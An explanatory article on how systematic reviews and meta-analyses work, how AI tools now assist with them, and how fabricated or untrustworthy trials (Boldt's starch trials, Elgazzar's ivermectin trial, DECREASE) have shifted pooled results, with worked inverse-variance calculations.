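# Automated Systematic Reviews and Untrustworthy Clinical Trials

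## What a systematic review does and where AI now takes part

A systematic review finds, appraises and summarises all the research on a question using a method fixed in advance. In medicine, the question is usually whether a treatment works, and the research consists mainly of randomised controlled trials (RCTs), which assign participants to treatments by chance. Most doctors follow clinical guidelines rather than reading each trial themselves. Most of those guidelines draw on systematic reviews, so a mistake in a review can affect patients. Cochrane, an international network of researchers, publishes many of the most trusted reviews and a handbook on how to do them.

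A medical review typically takes 10 to 14 months, according to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool* (2026), and reading thousands of abstracts takes the largest share of that time. Language models, AI systems trained on text, can read papers and answer questions about them, and they now do some of this work. Some products help with a single step. Review pipelines are software that carries out several steps in sequence, with or without human checks. For example, otto-SR screens papers and extracts their data, and *PARIS* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that works through a review from end to end.

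Systematic reviews by people or software start from published trials, some of which never took place as reported or contain errors that invalidate their results. Such trials have already distorted reviews of ivermectin as a treatment for Covid-19. An invented example, the Harbour trial, illustrates how one can enter a review. Its published report describes 200 adults in hospital with severe pneumonia, of whom 100 took a new drug and 100 took a placebo. Within 28 days, 10 people in the drug group and 25 in the placebo group had died.

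### From the protocol to the data table

The review team begins with a protocol, a written plan that sets out the question, the kinds of study that qualify, the outcomes of interest and the statistical methods. *Starting a review* (Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins, 2024), the opening chapter of Cochrane's handbook, explains that the plan has to come first because reviewers often know some of the evidence already, and that knowledge can influence which trials they include and which comparisons they make. For example, a team that had seen the Harbour result might choose deaths at 28 days as its main outcome because the drug appeared to reduce them.

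Review authors should also declare any use of AI in the protocol. Flemyng and colleagues (2025) set out the rules in a joint position statement for Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, all of which publish reviews. Authors may use AI if they can show that it does not compromise the rigour of the review, and a human must oversee it. They remain responsible for the result and must report any use in which the software makes or suggests a judgement.

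The next step is the search. In *Comprehensive Systematic and Scoping Review Searches and AI Tools*, Wills (2026) divides it into preliminary searches, a full search strategy, review by a colleague, corrections, and then translation of the syntax and subject headings from one database to another. A good search puts recall (the share of relevant studies that it finds) ahead of precision (the share of its results that are relevant), because the team can discard irrelevant papers later but cannot assess papers the search missed. Early language models favoured precision instead. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* describes a test by Wang and colleagues in which ChatGPT wrote precise queries that missed many of the studies an expert's query would find. Prompting the model to reason in guided steps raised its F1 score from 0.077 to 0.517. The F1 score combines precision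 and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

That test dates from 2023, and newer models write better queries. Limited access to databases is harder to fix. Margaret Foster, who directs evidence synthesis services at Texas A&M University's medical library, told The New Republic that AI tools do not have access to all the databases but give users the false sense that they have searched everything.

At least two people then screen the results independently, first by title and abstract and then by full text. The Harbour trial passes easily because it has the right patients, the right drug, a placebo group and a count of deaths. At this stage, reviewers judge whether a trial is relevant to the question, not whether it took place.

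Screening is the step that language models do best. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* gives AI-assisted screening a sensitivity, the share of eligible studies kept, of 87.8% to 95.8%. Specificity, the share of ineligible studies excluded, ranged more widely, from 44.2% to 80.9%. For a rough comparison, Flemyng and colleagues cite an estimate that a person screening abstracts alone has a 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. In five reviews covered by *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* (2026), Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, neither of them recent, found at least 90% of the eligible studies at the title and abstract stage and cut the reading by 62% to 97%.

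In the next step, data extraction, the reviewers copy the number of participants, the deaths and other details from each report into a table. According to Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026), in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI*, around 15% of the items that people extract contain an error, though most of the errors are minor. Language models make different mistakes. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* reports that they have left out outcomes and made up numbers, and warns that such errors can pass unnoticed into the pooled result. A person and a model together may do slightly better than people alone. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) cites a comparison in which accuracy was 91% with a model's help and 89% without it. For the Harbour trial, any competent extractor would enter 10 deaths out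 of 100 and 25 out of 100. If the trial's authors made those figures up, accurate extraction would still put them in the review.

### From the data table to a conclusion

Before combining the trials, reviewers assess each one's risk of bias, the chance that its design or conduct distorts its result. Cochrane's current tool, RoB 2, covers, among other things, how the investigators assigned participants to groups, handled missing data and measured the outcome. The Harbour report describes a computer-generated random sequence held at a separate site, identical tablets for both groups and complete follow-up. Two reviewers would probably rate the trial as low risk.

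Language models assess risk of bias better when the answer is stated in the text than when the tool requires a chain of judgements. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (2026) contrasts earlier results of over 85% accuracy on a simpler checklist with results on RoB 2 that fell as low as 57% for some parts. This is partly because the human judgements used for comparison are inconsistent. Sahu (2026), in *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment*, cites a study in which experienced reviewers using RoB 2 reached an overall kappa of only 0.16, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model's measured accuracy may therefore depend on which reviewers it is compared with. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment*,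 set a more modest goal for TRoB-1, a model they trained for this one task. They aimed to link its judgements to the trial report so that a reviewer can verify them.

The team can now work out what the trials found. In the Harbour trial, the risk of death was 10% with the drug and 25% with the placebo. Dividing 10% by 25% gives a risk ratio of 0.40. A risk ratio of 1 would mean the risk of death was the same in both groups, and a ratio below 1 means fewer deaths with the drug.

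Chance affects any such figure, so reviewers report it with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated trials. For the Harbour trial, the interval runs from 0.20 to 0.79. Because it excludes 1, the result is statistically significant, meaning that if the drug had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large less than one time in twenty. The calculation accounts only for chance and assumes the death counts are correct.

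Meta-analysis is the statistical step that combines the results of several trials into a pooled estimate. The usual method averages the logarithms of the risk ratios and gives more weight to trials with narrower confidence intervals, which are mostly the larger ones. In our hypothetical example, the search also found two other trials of the same drug, both honestly conducted.

| Trial | Deaths with drug | Deaths with placebo | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
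|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 10 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 0.40 (0.20 to 0.79) |
| Second trial | 34 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 0.85 (0.56 to 1.28) |
| Third trial | 51 of 300 | 60 of 300 | 0.85 (0.61 to 1.19) |
| Second and third pooled | 85 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 0.85 (0.65 to 1.10) |
| All three pooled | 95 of 600 | 125 of 600 | 0.77 (0.60 to 0.98) |

Harbour contributes a sixth of the participants, and adding it turns a result that chance could explain into a statistically significant one. The pooled rows use a fixed-effect model, which assumes that every trial estimates the same underlying effect. A common random-effects model, which lets the true effect vary from trial to trial, gives 0.73 (0.50 to 1.06) for all three. This model gives the small Harbour trial more weight, which pulls the average further down, but the interval widens to include 1. A team that chose the model after seeing both results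 could pick the one it liked, which is why Lasserson and colleagues have authors name the model in the protocol. General-purpose language models can do this arithmetic, so the choice of model needs the same care when software does the calculation.

Reviewers then rate how certain they are of the pooled result, usually with a scheme called GRADE. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high" and drops towards "very low" for any of five reasons: risk of bias, inconsistency between trials, indirect relevance to the question, imprecision and signs of unpublished studies. None of the five is a check on whether the data are genuine. AI can also draft these ratings and the plain-language summary. Flemyng and colleagues list both among the uses that authors must declare.

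Finally, reviewers have to keep the review up to date, since some of its evidence may be stale by the time it appears. Automation makes it more practical to run a living systematic review, which adds new trials as they come out. In its annual methods report, Cochrane (2026) announced a forthcoming handbook chapter on living reviews and said it expected the first findings later in the year from CESAR, a study that tests AI tools in reviews already under way. Such findings are overdue. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 89% of respondents had used an automation tool for reviews, and the biggest barrier to using one was not knowing how well it performed.

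### Risk of bias and trustworthiness

Suppose that nobody ever ran the Harbour trial and that its author typed 200 rows of made-up results into a spreadsheet. The risk-of-bias rating would not change, because reviewers base it mostly on what the authors wrote about their methods, and a person who invents patients can just as easily invent a flawless random sequence. An honest team may even get a worse rating, because real patients drop out, miss appointments and guess which tablet they are taking, and the team has to report this.

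Cochrane's editorial *When beauty is but skin deep* (2021) says that risk-of-bias tools "assume that the data are real". *INSPECT-SR* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a tool for judging whether trials are trustworthy, adds that risk-of-bias tools do not seem to catch false trials by accident either. Checking whether a trial took place as reported and whether its data are believable requires a separate integrity assessment, which draws on different evidence, such as the trial's registration, its ethics approval and the plausibility of its numbers.

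Conversely, a truthful trial may be at high risk of bias, for example because everyone in it knew who was taking the drug. Reviewers can keep such a trial and allow for its weakness when they grade the evidence, but they can't make a similar allowance for invented deaths. A language model with a perfect score on RoB 2 would still rate the fabricated Harbour trial at low risk, because that is the correct answer to the tool's questions.

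### Problematic studies, retractions and expressions of concern

Cochrane calls a trial like this a "problematic study". The 2021 editorial defines it as any study, published or unpublished, with "serious questions about the trustworthiness of the data or findings", whether or not a journal has retracted it. A retraction is a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper. An expression of concern is a weaker notice that a paper is in doubt and the matter is unresolved.

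Many problematic studies have not been retracted. Before a journal retracts a paper, someone has to notice and report the problem, and the editors have to investigate. Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* that retraction comes a mean of about 34 months after publication, and may take more than a decade for papers by serial offenders. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that reviewers cannot rely on retraction status alone.

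A study can also be problematic without being fraudulent. Suppose the Harbour trial did take place, but a programmer swapped the codes for drug and placebo. The 25 deaths then belong to the drug group, the true risk ratio is 2.5, and a review that includes the published figures recommends a drug that may be killing people. A reviewer often cannot tell an error like this from fabrication, and Wilkinson and colleagues stress that doubting a trial is not the same as accusing someone of misconduct.

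Mo and colleagues cite an analysis that attributed 67.4% of retractions to misconduct and 21.3% to honest mistakes. The misconduct figure includes plagiarism and duplicate publication, where the underlying data may be sound.

### Does automation spread false trials or help to catch them?

Human reviewers sometimes notice problems in a trial because they have read every trial on the subject. Bero (2025), in *Why systematic reviewers should lead the charge for research integrity*, argues that this gives them an unusual chance to spot discrepancies and implausible results. A pipeline that only checks eligibility and extracts numbers replaces some of that reading. It also shortens the time between a trial's publication and its inclusion in a pooled estimate, which leaves less time for anyone to raise concerns.

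Software can run checks that few review teams have time for. Mo and colleagues propose that a pipeline look up every trial's retraction status as soon as the search finds it, compare the registered plan with the published outcomes, and pass doubtful trials to a person before anyone extracts their data. Most of the components exist, but in July 2026 they found no widely adopted system that combined them. They also warn that a fabricated trial with plausible patient data and correct arithmetic will pass the statistical checks, and that generative AI has made convincing false papers easier to produce.

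## How false trials have changed pooled results

The harm a false trial does to a review depends on how its results are combined with those of the honest trials. In the Harbour example, one false trial moved the pooled risk ratio from 0.85 to 0.77. False trials in real reviews have had both smaller and larger effects. Seven of them masked a small increase in deaths from a common hospital treatment, and another helped make an ineffective drug appear to prevent most deaths from Covid-19.

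### How a meta-analysis weights its trials

Statisticians call the weighted average behind the Harbour table inverse-variance weighting. It uses the natural logarithms of the risk ratios because on a log scale a halving of the risk and a doubling of it lie equally far from zero, the value for no effect. Each log risk ratio has a standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to have moved it. The square of the standard error is the variance, and a trial's weight is 1 divided by its variance. Writing y for a trial's log risk ratio and w for its weight, the pooled result and its standard error are:

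$$w_i = \frac{1}{SE_i^2}, \qquad \hat{y} = \frac{\sum w_i y_i}{\sum w_i}, \qquad SE(\hat{y}) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum w_i}}$$

A trial with half the standard error of another therefore counts four times as much.

For deaths, the variance depends more on how many people died than on how many took part. If a of the n₁ patients on the drug died, and c of the n₂ patients on placebo, then:

$$SE^2 = \frac{1}{a} - \frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{c} - \frac{1}{n_2}$$

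The Harbour trial, with 10 and 25 deaths, has a variance of 0.12 and a weight of 8.3. The third trial in that example, with 51 and 60 deaths, has three times as many patients and a weight of 33.8, about four times that of the Harbour trial. Anyone who invents a trial also sets its weight by choosing the numbers of patients and deaths.

Papers usually report a confidence interval but not the standard error, which a reader can calculate from the interval. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the log risk ratio, so the standard error is the difference between the logs of the upper and lower limits, divided by 3.92. A reader can then use a pocket calculator to work out what the doubtful trials contributed to a published meta-analysis.

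### Hydroxyethyl starch

Hydroxyethyl starch is a synthetic fluid that hospitals gave by drip to critically ill patients to restore their blood volume. It costs more than salt solutions, and much of the evidence in its favour came from Joachim Boldt, a German anaesthetist. In 2009 readers questioned one of his papers, which compared starch with the blood protein albumin in heart surgery. *The Boldt scandal still in need of action* (Wiedermann and Joannidis, 2018) reports that the study had no ethics approval and that the hospital had not supplied albumin for heart surgery since 1999. The journal retracted the paper in 2010. In 2011 the editors of 18 journals announced that they would retract 88 of his papers because the authorities could not confirm ethics approval for them.

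Ryan Zarychanski and his colleagues in Canada had already published a review of starch, *Renal outcomes and mortality following hydroxyethyl starch resuscitation of critically ill patients*, that included seven trials Boldt had co-authored. The editors of the journal, *Open Medicine*, added a warning to the title, asking readers to interpret the review "with extreme caution" until the group had redone the analysis.

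*Association of hydroxyethyl starch administration with mortality and acute kidney injury* (Zarychanski, Abou-Setta and colleagues, 2013) included 38 trials that compared starch with other fluids, 35 of which reported deaths. The risk ratio for death was 1.07 (1.00 to 1.14) with every trial included and 1.09 (1.02 to 1.17) without the seven Boldt trials. For those seven alone it was 0.91 (0.74 to 1.12), which slightly favours starch, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Fluid replacement with hydroxyethyl starch linked with higher mortality* (2013).

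These intervals are enough to reconstruct the pooled result. For the Boldt trials, the log of 1.12 is 0.113 and the log of 0.74 is −0.301. The difference is 0.414, and dividing by 3.92 gives a standard error of 0.1057. The same steps give a standard error of 0.0350 for the other 28 trials.

| Trials | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Log risk ratio | Standard error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
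| Boldt's seven | 0.91 (0.74 to 1.12) | −0.094 | 0.1057 | 89.5 |
| Other 28 | 1.09 (1.02 to 1.17) | 0.086 | 0.0350 | 816.3 |
| All 35 pooled | 1.07 (1.00 to 1.14) | 0.068 | 0.0332 | 905.8 |

The last row is the weighted average of the two log risk ratios, 0.068, which converts to a risk ratio of 1.07. The standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total weight, 905.8. That comes to 0.0332, which gives a confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.14. The risk ratio and interval both match the published ones.

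Boldt's trials had 590 of the 10,880 patients, about 5%, but 10% of the weight in the pooled result. Since a trial's weight depends largely on how many patients died, the death rate must have been higher in his trials than in the others.

Removing Boldt's trials barely changed the estimate, but it changed the conclusion because the lower limit had been almost exactly 1. When Zarychanski and colleagues included the trials, they could say only that starch did not reduce deaths. After excluding the trials, they reported a significant increase in deaths, equivalent to about one extra death for every 66 patients treated, and more kidney failure. People also disagreed about how to read the first result. MDedge's *Hydroxyethyl starch riskier in acute fluid resuscitation*, a news report for doctors, described 1.07 as already significant, and the calculation above puts the unrounded lower limit at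 1.003. A careful reader would have worried about starch either way, but a guideline committee looking for a significant result might not have.

*Hydroxyethyl starch more harm than good*, an outside appraisal by the Centre for Reviews and Dissemination at the University of York, judged the conclusion reliable. It also cited a separate review of patients with sepsis, in which starch led to more dialysis, transfusions and serious adverse events.

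The seven trials had not been retracted. Investigators had checked ethics records only for studies published from 1999 onwards, after Boldt moved from the University of Giessen to a hospital in Ludwigshafen, and these seven were older. A reviewer or program that looked up the retraction status of every trial in 2013 would have passed all seven. Zarychanski and colleagues caught them because they knew the author's name and ran the analysis with and without his trials.

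Nobody has shown that Boldt made up the data in all seven, but the older papers look no better than the later ones. Wiedermann and Joannidis cite an analysis by John Carlisle, an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, who examined 79 of Boldt's randomised trials for patterns that chance would rarely produce. He found them in 13 of the 44 retracted trials and 10 of the 35 unretracted ones, nearly the same proportion. Boldt had also published more than 200 single-centre trials in 25 years, which Wiedermann and Joannidis call almost impossible.

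Journals were slow to retract the older papers. Retraction Watch's *The new retraction record holder is a German anesthesiologist, with 184* (2023) describes a wave of retractions that included a heart surgery study from 1988. By 2026 Boldt's count had reached 240, according to Retraction Watch's *Now, 240*, and one journal had just retracted eight articles that its editors had deliberately left unretracted 15 years earlier. The University of Giessen had by then advised journals to retract every article for which Boldt was the responsible author, even where nobody had proved falsification. A paper that passes a retraction check can therefore still be retracted decades after publication.

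### Ivermectin

The starch trials moved the pooled result by two hundredths. A false trial of ivermectin, a cheap drug against parasites that many doctors hoped would treat Covid-19, helped produce an apparent effect that was probably not real.

Around the start of 2021, Andrew Hill, a pharmacologist at the University of Liverpool, presented an early meta-analysis of ivermectin trials in which the risk ratio for death was 0.17 (0.08 to 0.35), an 83% reduction. Paul Sax, the editor who later published the analysis, describes what followed in NEJM's *The Rise and Fall of Ivermectin* (2022). The researchers behind the largest trial repeatedly assured Hill that their data were sound. By the time a journal published the analysis, newer trials had cut the reduction to 56%, which was still highly significant. Shortly afterwards, news broke that one of the trials was fraudulent.

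That trial was an Egyptian study by Elgazzar and colleagues. It was available only as a preprint (a paper posted online before peer review). The preprint server removed it on 14 July 2021 after receiving evidence of plagiarism and data anomalies. Hill retracted his meta-analysis and redid it.

In the new version, *Ivermectin for COVID-19* (2022), Hill, Mirchandani and Pilkington graded the trials using Cochrane's risk-of-bias measures and, where they could get it, the raw data. All the trials pooled together showed a clear survival benefit. They then removed the Elgazzar trial, next the trials at high risk of bias, and finally those with lesser concerns, leaving only low-risk trials. As they removed trials, the benefit shrank almost to nothing, with a final risk ratio of 0.96 (0.56 to 1.66). The Elgazzar trial alone had a risk ratio of 0.08 (0.02 to 0.35).

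The Elgazzar trial's confidence interval implies a standard error of 0.73, which gives it an inverse-variance weight of only 1.9, against 13.0 for the low-risk trials together. Pooling the two gives a risk ratio of 0.70 (0.42 to 1.17). Elgazzar has only an eighth of the total weight, but its result is so extreme that adding it turns no visible effect into an apparent 30% reduction in deaths. The pooled result is not statistically significant, but most of the other flawed trials had effects in the same direction.

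#### Did the benefit survive without the Elgazzar trial?

Andrew Bryant, Theresa Lawrie and colleagues also included the Elgazzar trial in their review, *Ivermectin for Prevention and Treatment of COVID-19 Infection*, which pooled 24 trials and, like Hill's, had a favourable result. A newspaper report said that removing Elgazzar would reverse the conclusions of most positive reviews. Bryant, Lawrie and Edmund Fordham replied in a 2021 letter. They reran the analysis without the trial and got a risk ratio for death of 0.51 (0.27 to 0.95), a 49% reduction in risk that was still statistically significant. For preventing infection, the ratio without Elgazzar was 0.13 (0.08 to 0.21), almost the same as before. They also noted that the World Health Organization had left the trial out of its analysis in March 2021 and still found 81% lower odds of death.

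They were right that their conclusion did not depend on Elgazzar alone, and the newspaper's claim was too strong as applied to their review. But a leave-one-out analysis, which drops one trial and pools the rest, tests only whether the result depends on that trial. It assumes that the remaining trials are sound.

At least one of the remaining trials was also in doubt. Retraction Watch's *Ivermectin papers slapped with expressions of concern* (2022) reports that researchers who check published data had found implausible differences between the treatment groups at the start of a second trial, by an Iranian team led by Niaee. Bryant's meta-analysis received an expression of concern. A notice on a related ivermectin paper stated that excluding the suspicious data "appears to raise questions" about whether the drug lowers mortality, though the investigation was still incomplete. For further support,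 the 2021 letter had cited the first version of Hill's meta-analysis, which he later retracted.

Cruciani and colleagues (2021), in *Ivermectin for Prophylaxis and Treatment of COVID-19*, found a less favourable result in a smaller set of trials. Among 304 patients with severe disease, ivermectin lowered the risk of death by 17 percentage points (10 to 24). Without the Elgazzar trial, the reduction was 14 points, and the interval ran from a 30-point reduction to a 2-point increase. The estimate changed little, but the interval widened enough to include no effect. Even a false trial that roughly agrees with the others can do harm, by making the pooled result look more certain than the other trials justify.

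Cruciani and colleagues submitted their paper in August 2021, weeks after the server withdrew the preprint, and explained in a *Correction* that they had not known about the withdrawal. A retraction check on the day of submission should have caught this trial, unlike the starch trials. They also wrote that they had assessed risk of bias with the appropriate checklists and had rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low, which at least warned readers not to rely on it.

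Bryant and his co-authors also defended the original decision to include Elgazzar. The trial met the criteria in their protocol, so they had "no basis for excluding" it, and they argued that doubts about reliability belong in the risk-of-bias assessment. That fairly describes how most reviews worked at the time, but the same practice let the trial in, because risk-of-bias tools are designed on the assumption that the reported data are real. A review pipeline that admits every trial meeting its written criteria would have made the same decision faster.

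More elaborate statistics did not help either. A companion letter in the same issue described a Bayesian analysis, which calculates how probable each hypothesis is given the data. With the Niaee trial dropped, the analysis gave a probability of over 99% for a causal link between severity, ivermectin and mortality. That figure depends on the trials included, just as a confidence interval does.

#### What the later trials found

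Larger trials by other groups, summarised in Critical Care Reviews' *REMAP-CAP ivermectin for COVID-19*, provided a better test of ivermectin. TOGETHER found no benefit from early treatment in people who were not in hospital. COVID-OUT found no clinically important benefit. ACTIV-6 tried a standard dose and then a higher one for six days, and neither sped up recovery. PRINCIPLE found no meaningful improvement in recovery or hospital admissions.

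These trials mostly enrolled outpatients, few of whom die of Covid-19, so they cannot directly refute a claim about deaths among people in hospital. REMAP-CAP did study hospital patients, but its investigators stopped recruiting early because too few people were joining. With only 150 patients in the analysis, the trial could not rule out either benefit or harm. Among the critically ill, 35.1% survived to leave hospital with ivermectin and 37.5% without it.

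In *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) combined 40 trials with 23,243 participants. The risk ratio for death was 0.94 (0.74 to 1.20) in hospital patients and 0.88 (0.55 to 1.42) in outpatients. Both intervals exclude the 0.51 that Bryant and his co-authors had reported without the Elgazzar trial. A modest benefit remains possible, but a halving of the death rate is no longer plausible.

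The claim about prevention has also weakened. *Ivermectin for the prevention of COVID-19* (Hill, Mirchandani and colleagues, 2022) found four randomised trials and rated none as low risk. One was potentially fraudulent, two were at high risk of bias and the last raised some concerns. In the 2026 meta-analysis, the risk ratio for infection was 0.37, with an interval from 0.12 to 1.20. The apparent effect is still large, but there is too little evidence to distinguish it from chance, whereas Bryant's interval of 0.08 to 0.21 had suggested near certainty.

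### Beta-blockers before surgery

Beta-blockers slow the heart and lower blood pressure. Because operations strain the heart, doctors hoped that starting the drugs beforehand would prevent heart attacks. The main evidence that this saved lives came from DECREASE, a series of Dutch trials led by Don Poldermans. *Quantity Over Quality*, a critique of the measures used to grade American hospitals, describes how quickly the results became policy. Poldermans's team stopped the first trial early because the survival benefit seemed overwhelming, and published it in 1999. American agencies then listed beta-blockers before surgery among their safe practices, and a national programme began using them as a measure of hospital quality.

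In 2008 a much larger trial called POISE, with more than 8,000 participants, found more deaths with the drugs. The Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam later investigated DECREASE. The investigators concluded that the data in one of the trials were fictitious, and found that the committee said to have judged the outcomes in another had never existed. Their inquiry went back only ten years, so it did not cover the original 1999 trial. As with Boldt, the oldest and most influential work was left out. No one has established whether the 1999 trial was sound.

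*Perioperative beta blockade in noncardiac surgery* (2014), a systematic review for the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association, analysed the DECREASE trials separately. The risk ratio for death was 0.42 (0.15 to 1.22) in the DECREASE trials and 1.30 (1.03 to 1.64) in the others. The difference was larger for deaths from heart disease and stroke, with risk ratios of 0.17 in DECREASE and 1.25 in the other trials. POISE was large enough that it could have explained the difference by itself, so the reviewers repeated the comparison without it and found the same pattern.

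Pooling the two figures for all deaths gives 1.23 (0.98 to 1.55). DECREASE has less than 5% of the weight in that calculation, but including it makes a significant increase in deaths inconclusive. A committee that read the pooled figure as "no effect on mortality" could then give more attention to the real fall in non-fatal heart attacks. European guidelines still recommended the drugs for many patients in 2013, almost two years after the first findings against DECREASE.

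*Beta-blocker efficacy across different cardiovascular indications*, a 2020 umbrella review of existing meta-analyses, found that treating 72 patients prevents one heart attack, while one extra patient dies for every 214 treated and one extra patient has a stroke for every 352. These risks are small for each patient, but they add up to many deaths and strokes when guidelines recommend the treatment across millions of operations.

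Removing the DECREASE trials also left a gap in the evidence. In those trials, doctors were supposed to start the drug well before the operation and raise the dose gradually, whereas most of the other trials started it within a day of surgery. The 2014 review therefore concluded that starting a day or less before surgery prevents heart attacks but raises the risk of stroke and death, and that there was too little evidence to judge an earlier start. Removing false trials from a review sometimes shows that nobody has run the trial needed to answer the question.

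### Supplements in pregnancy

In the cases described so far, reviewers knew which trials to doubt because of a scandal. More recently, some Cochrane teams have screened every trial in a review for trustworthiness, including trials that no one had complained about.

Excluding untrustworthy trials changed the findings of a Cochrane review of calcium supplements in pregnancy. The World Health Organization recommends calcium to women whose diets contain little of it, to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Earlier versions of the review supported that advice. The 2025 update removed the trials that failed its screening. AusDoc's *Cochrane review casts doubt over benefits of calcium during pregnancy* reports that ten trials remained, with more than 37,000 women. They provided no convincing evidence that calcium helps. In Cochrane's *New evidence questions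 the benefit of calcium supplements in pregnancy*, co-author Catherine Cluver said that the supposed benefit disappeared once the team excluded the unreliable studies.

Cluver also attributed the change in the conclusion to other corrections. Small trials of calcium had tended to show larger effects than big ones, and random-effects models make this problem worse by giving small trials more weight. Trials with disappointing results may also never have been published. The change therefore reflects both the integrity screening and the dominance of the large trials, and shouldn't be attributed entirely to false data.

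In *Trustworthiness assessment as an inclusion criterion for systematic reviews*, Weeks, Cuthbert and Alfirevic (2023) applied a screening checklist to 18 published Cochrane reviews of nutrition during and after pregnancy, and compared each review's results before and after. Fourteen reviews lost trials, and one lost 70% of them. In 13 of the 14, at least one of the main results changed in size, direction or certainty. The researchers judged the change clinically important in six of the 14, and in the other eight a doctor would have given much the same advice as before.

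A 2019 Cochrane review pooled 30 trials with 7,033 women and concluded that vitamin D alone probably reduces the risk of pre-eclampsia. NutraIngredients' *Vitamin D and pregnancy* (2024) reports that the 2024 update excluded the questionable trials before reaching its conclusions.

Weeks and colleagues removed 93 trials. Their checklist included a question about whether a trial's results looked implausible beside the others, which could raise the suspicion that reviewers were discarding results they disliked, but none of the removals depended on the answer. The usual grounds were missing registration or ethics documents and features of the trial that seemed unfeasible, such as publication less than six months after the trial had ended. Only three of the 93 trials had a retraction or an expression of concern.

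A trial can fail the checklist without being false. Some failed because only a conference abstract existed and the authors could not supply the rest, and others failed after nobody answered the reviewers' emails. Thirty-five trials that failed at first passed once their authors sent more information. The changed results show what these reviews find without trials that nobody could verify, but they do not prove that the original results were wrong.

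### What decides whether one false trial matters

A single formula covers all the cases with published risk ratios. Adding a false trial to a set of honest ones moves the pooled log risk ratio by:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{w_{\text{false}}}{w_{\text{false}} + w_{\text{honest}}} \times (y_{\text{false}} - y_{\text{honest}})$$

The fraction is the false trial's share of the total weight. The bracket is the difference between its result and the honest trials' result, also on the log scale. The table's last two columns come from applying the fixed-effect formulas to the published intervals. For ivermectin, "other trials" means only those at low risk of bias.

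| Doubtful trials | Their risk ratio for death | Other trials | Doubtful trials' share of weight | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boldt (starch) | 0.91 | 1.09 (1.02 to 1.17) | 10% | 1.07 (1.00 to 1.14) |
| DECREASE (beta-blockers) | 0.42 | 1.30 (1.03 to 1.64) | 5% | 1.23 (0.98 to 1.55) |
| Elgazzar (ivermectin) | 0.08 | 0.96 (0.56 to 1.66) | 13% | 0.70 (0.42 to 1.17) |

Boldt's trials and Elgazzar's had similar shares of the weight, but the Elgazzar result was so much further from the other results that it moved the pooled estimate about 17 times as far on the log scale. The more extreme a false trial's result is, the less weight it needs to move the estimate by a given amount. A false trial with a risk ratio of 0.50 needs about a third of the total weight to lower a pooled risk ratio from 1.00 to 0.80, while one with a risk ratio of 0.08 needs only 9%.

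A reviewer or program that looks for outliers will catch extreme fabrications but miss moderate ones. The gap between Elgazzar and the low-risk trials is about three times its standard error, which chance would produce less than once in 500 comparisons. The DECREASE gap just passes the usual threshold for significance, and the gap for Boldt's seven trials does not. Zarychanski and colleagues reported an I² of 0% both with and without Boldt's trials. I² estimates how much of the variation between trials goes beyond chance, so by that measure his trials were consistent with the others.

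A false trial changes a pooled result less when there are more genuine trials to dilute it. Adding Elgazzar to the low-risk trials that Hill had in early 2022 lowers the risk ratio from 0.96 to 0.70, but adding it to the hospital estimate from the 2026 meta-analysis would lower the ratio only from 0.94 to 0.88. False trials therefore do the most damage when a treatment is new and there are few other trials to pool, which is also when doctors are most eager for an answer. Ivermectin was in that position in early 2021, as were beta-blockers before POISE.

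How much a shift matters to patients depends on where the pooled result lies without the false trials. Boldt's trials had the smallest effect of the three on the estimate, but they changed the conclusion because the interval ended so close to 1. The VITALITY study made the same before-and-after comparison for many meta-analyses that contained retracted trials.

The starch case also shows a weakness in leave-one-out analysis, which Bryant and his co-authors relied on and which software can run in seconds. Boldt's seven trials each had 1.4% of the weight on average. Dropping a typical one leaves the risk ratio at 1.07, so a reviewer who tested the trials one by one would have concluded that none of them mattered. The reviewer can see their effect on the conclusion only by grouping the trials by investigator and dropping all seven at once.

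## How often untrustworthy trials reach reviews and guidelines

The starch, ivermectin and beta-blocker trials became notorious because they did so much damage, so they are a poor guide to how often false trials distort reviews. Published estimates of the problem range from 0.15% to 44%, mostly because researchers counted different things and divided by different totals.

### Following retracted trials into reviews

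The largest study is VITALITY, reported in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025). It identified 1,330 retracted randomised trials in humans from Retraction Watch's database. For 71% of them, the recorded reasons for retraction included a problem with the data.

The team then searched more than 82,000 citations of those trials in Google Scholar and Scopus for systematic reviews that had pooled the trials' results. They found 847 reviews, containing 4,095 meta-analyses that each included at least one retracted trial. These meta-analyses included 312 of the retracted trials, fewer than a quarter of the total.

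The researchers first tried to reproduce each published result with the original data and method, and accepted a match only if the figures agreed to within about 0.01. They succeeded for 3,902 meta-analyses. They then removed the retracted trials and repeated the calculations.

| What changed without the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% (6.8% to 10.1%) |
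| Statistical significance | 16.0% (14.2% to 17.9%) |
| Direction or significance | 20.6% (18.5% to 22.8%) |
| Both direction and significance | 3.9% (2.5% to 5.2%) |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% (13.5% to 17.9%) |

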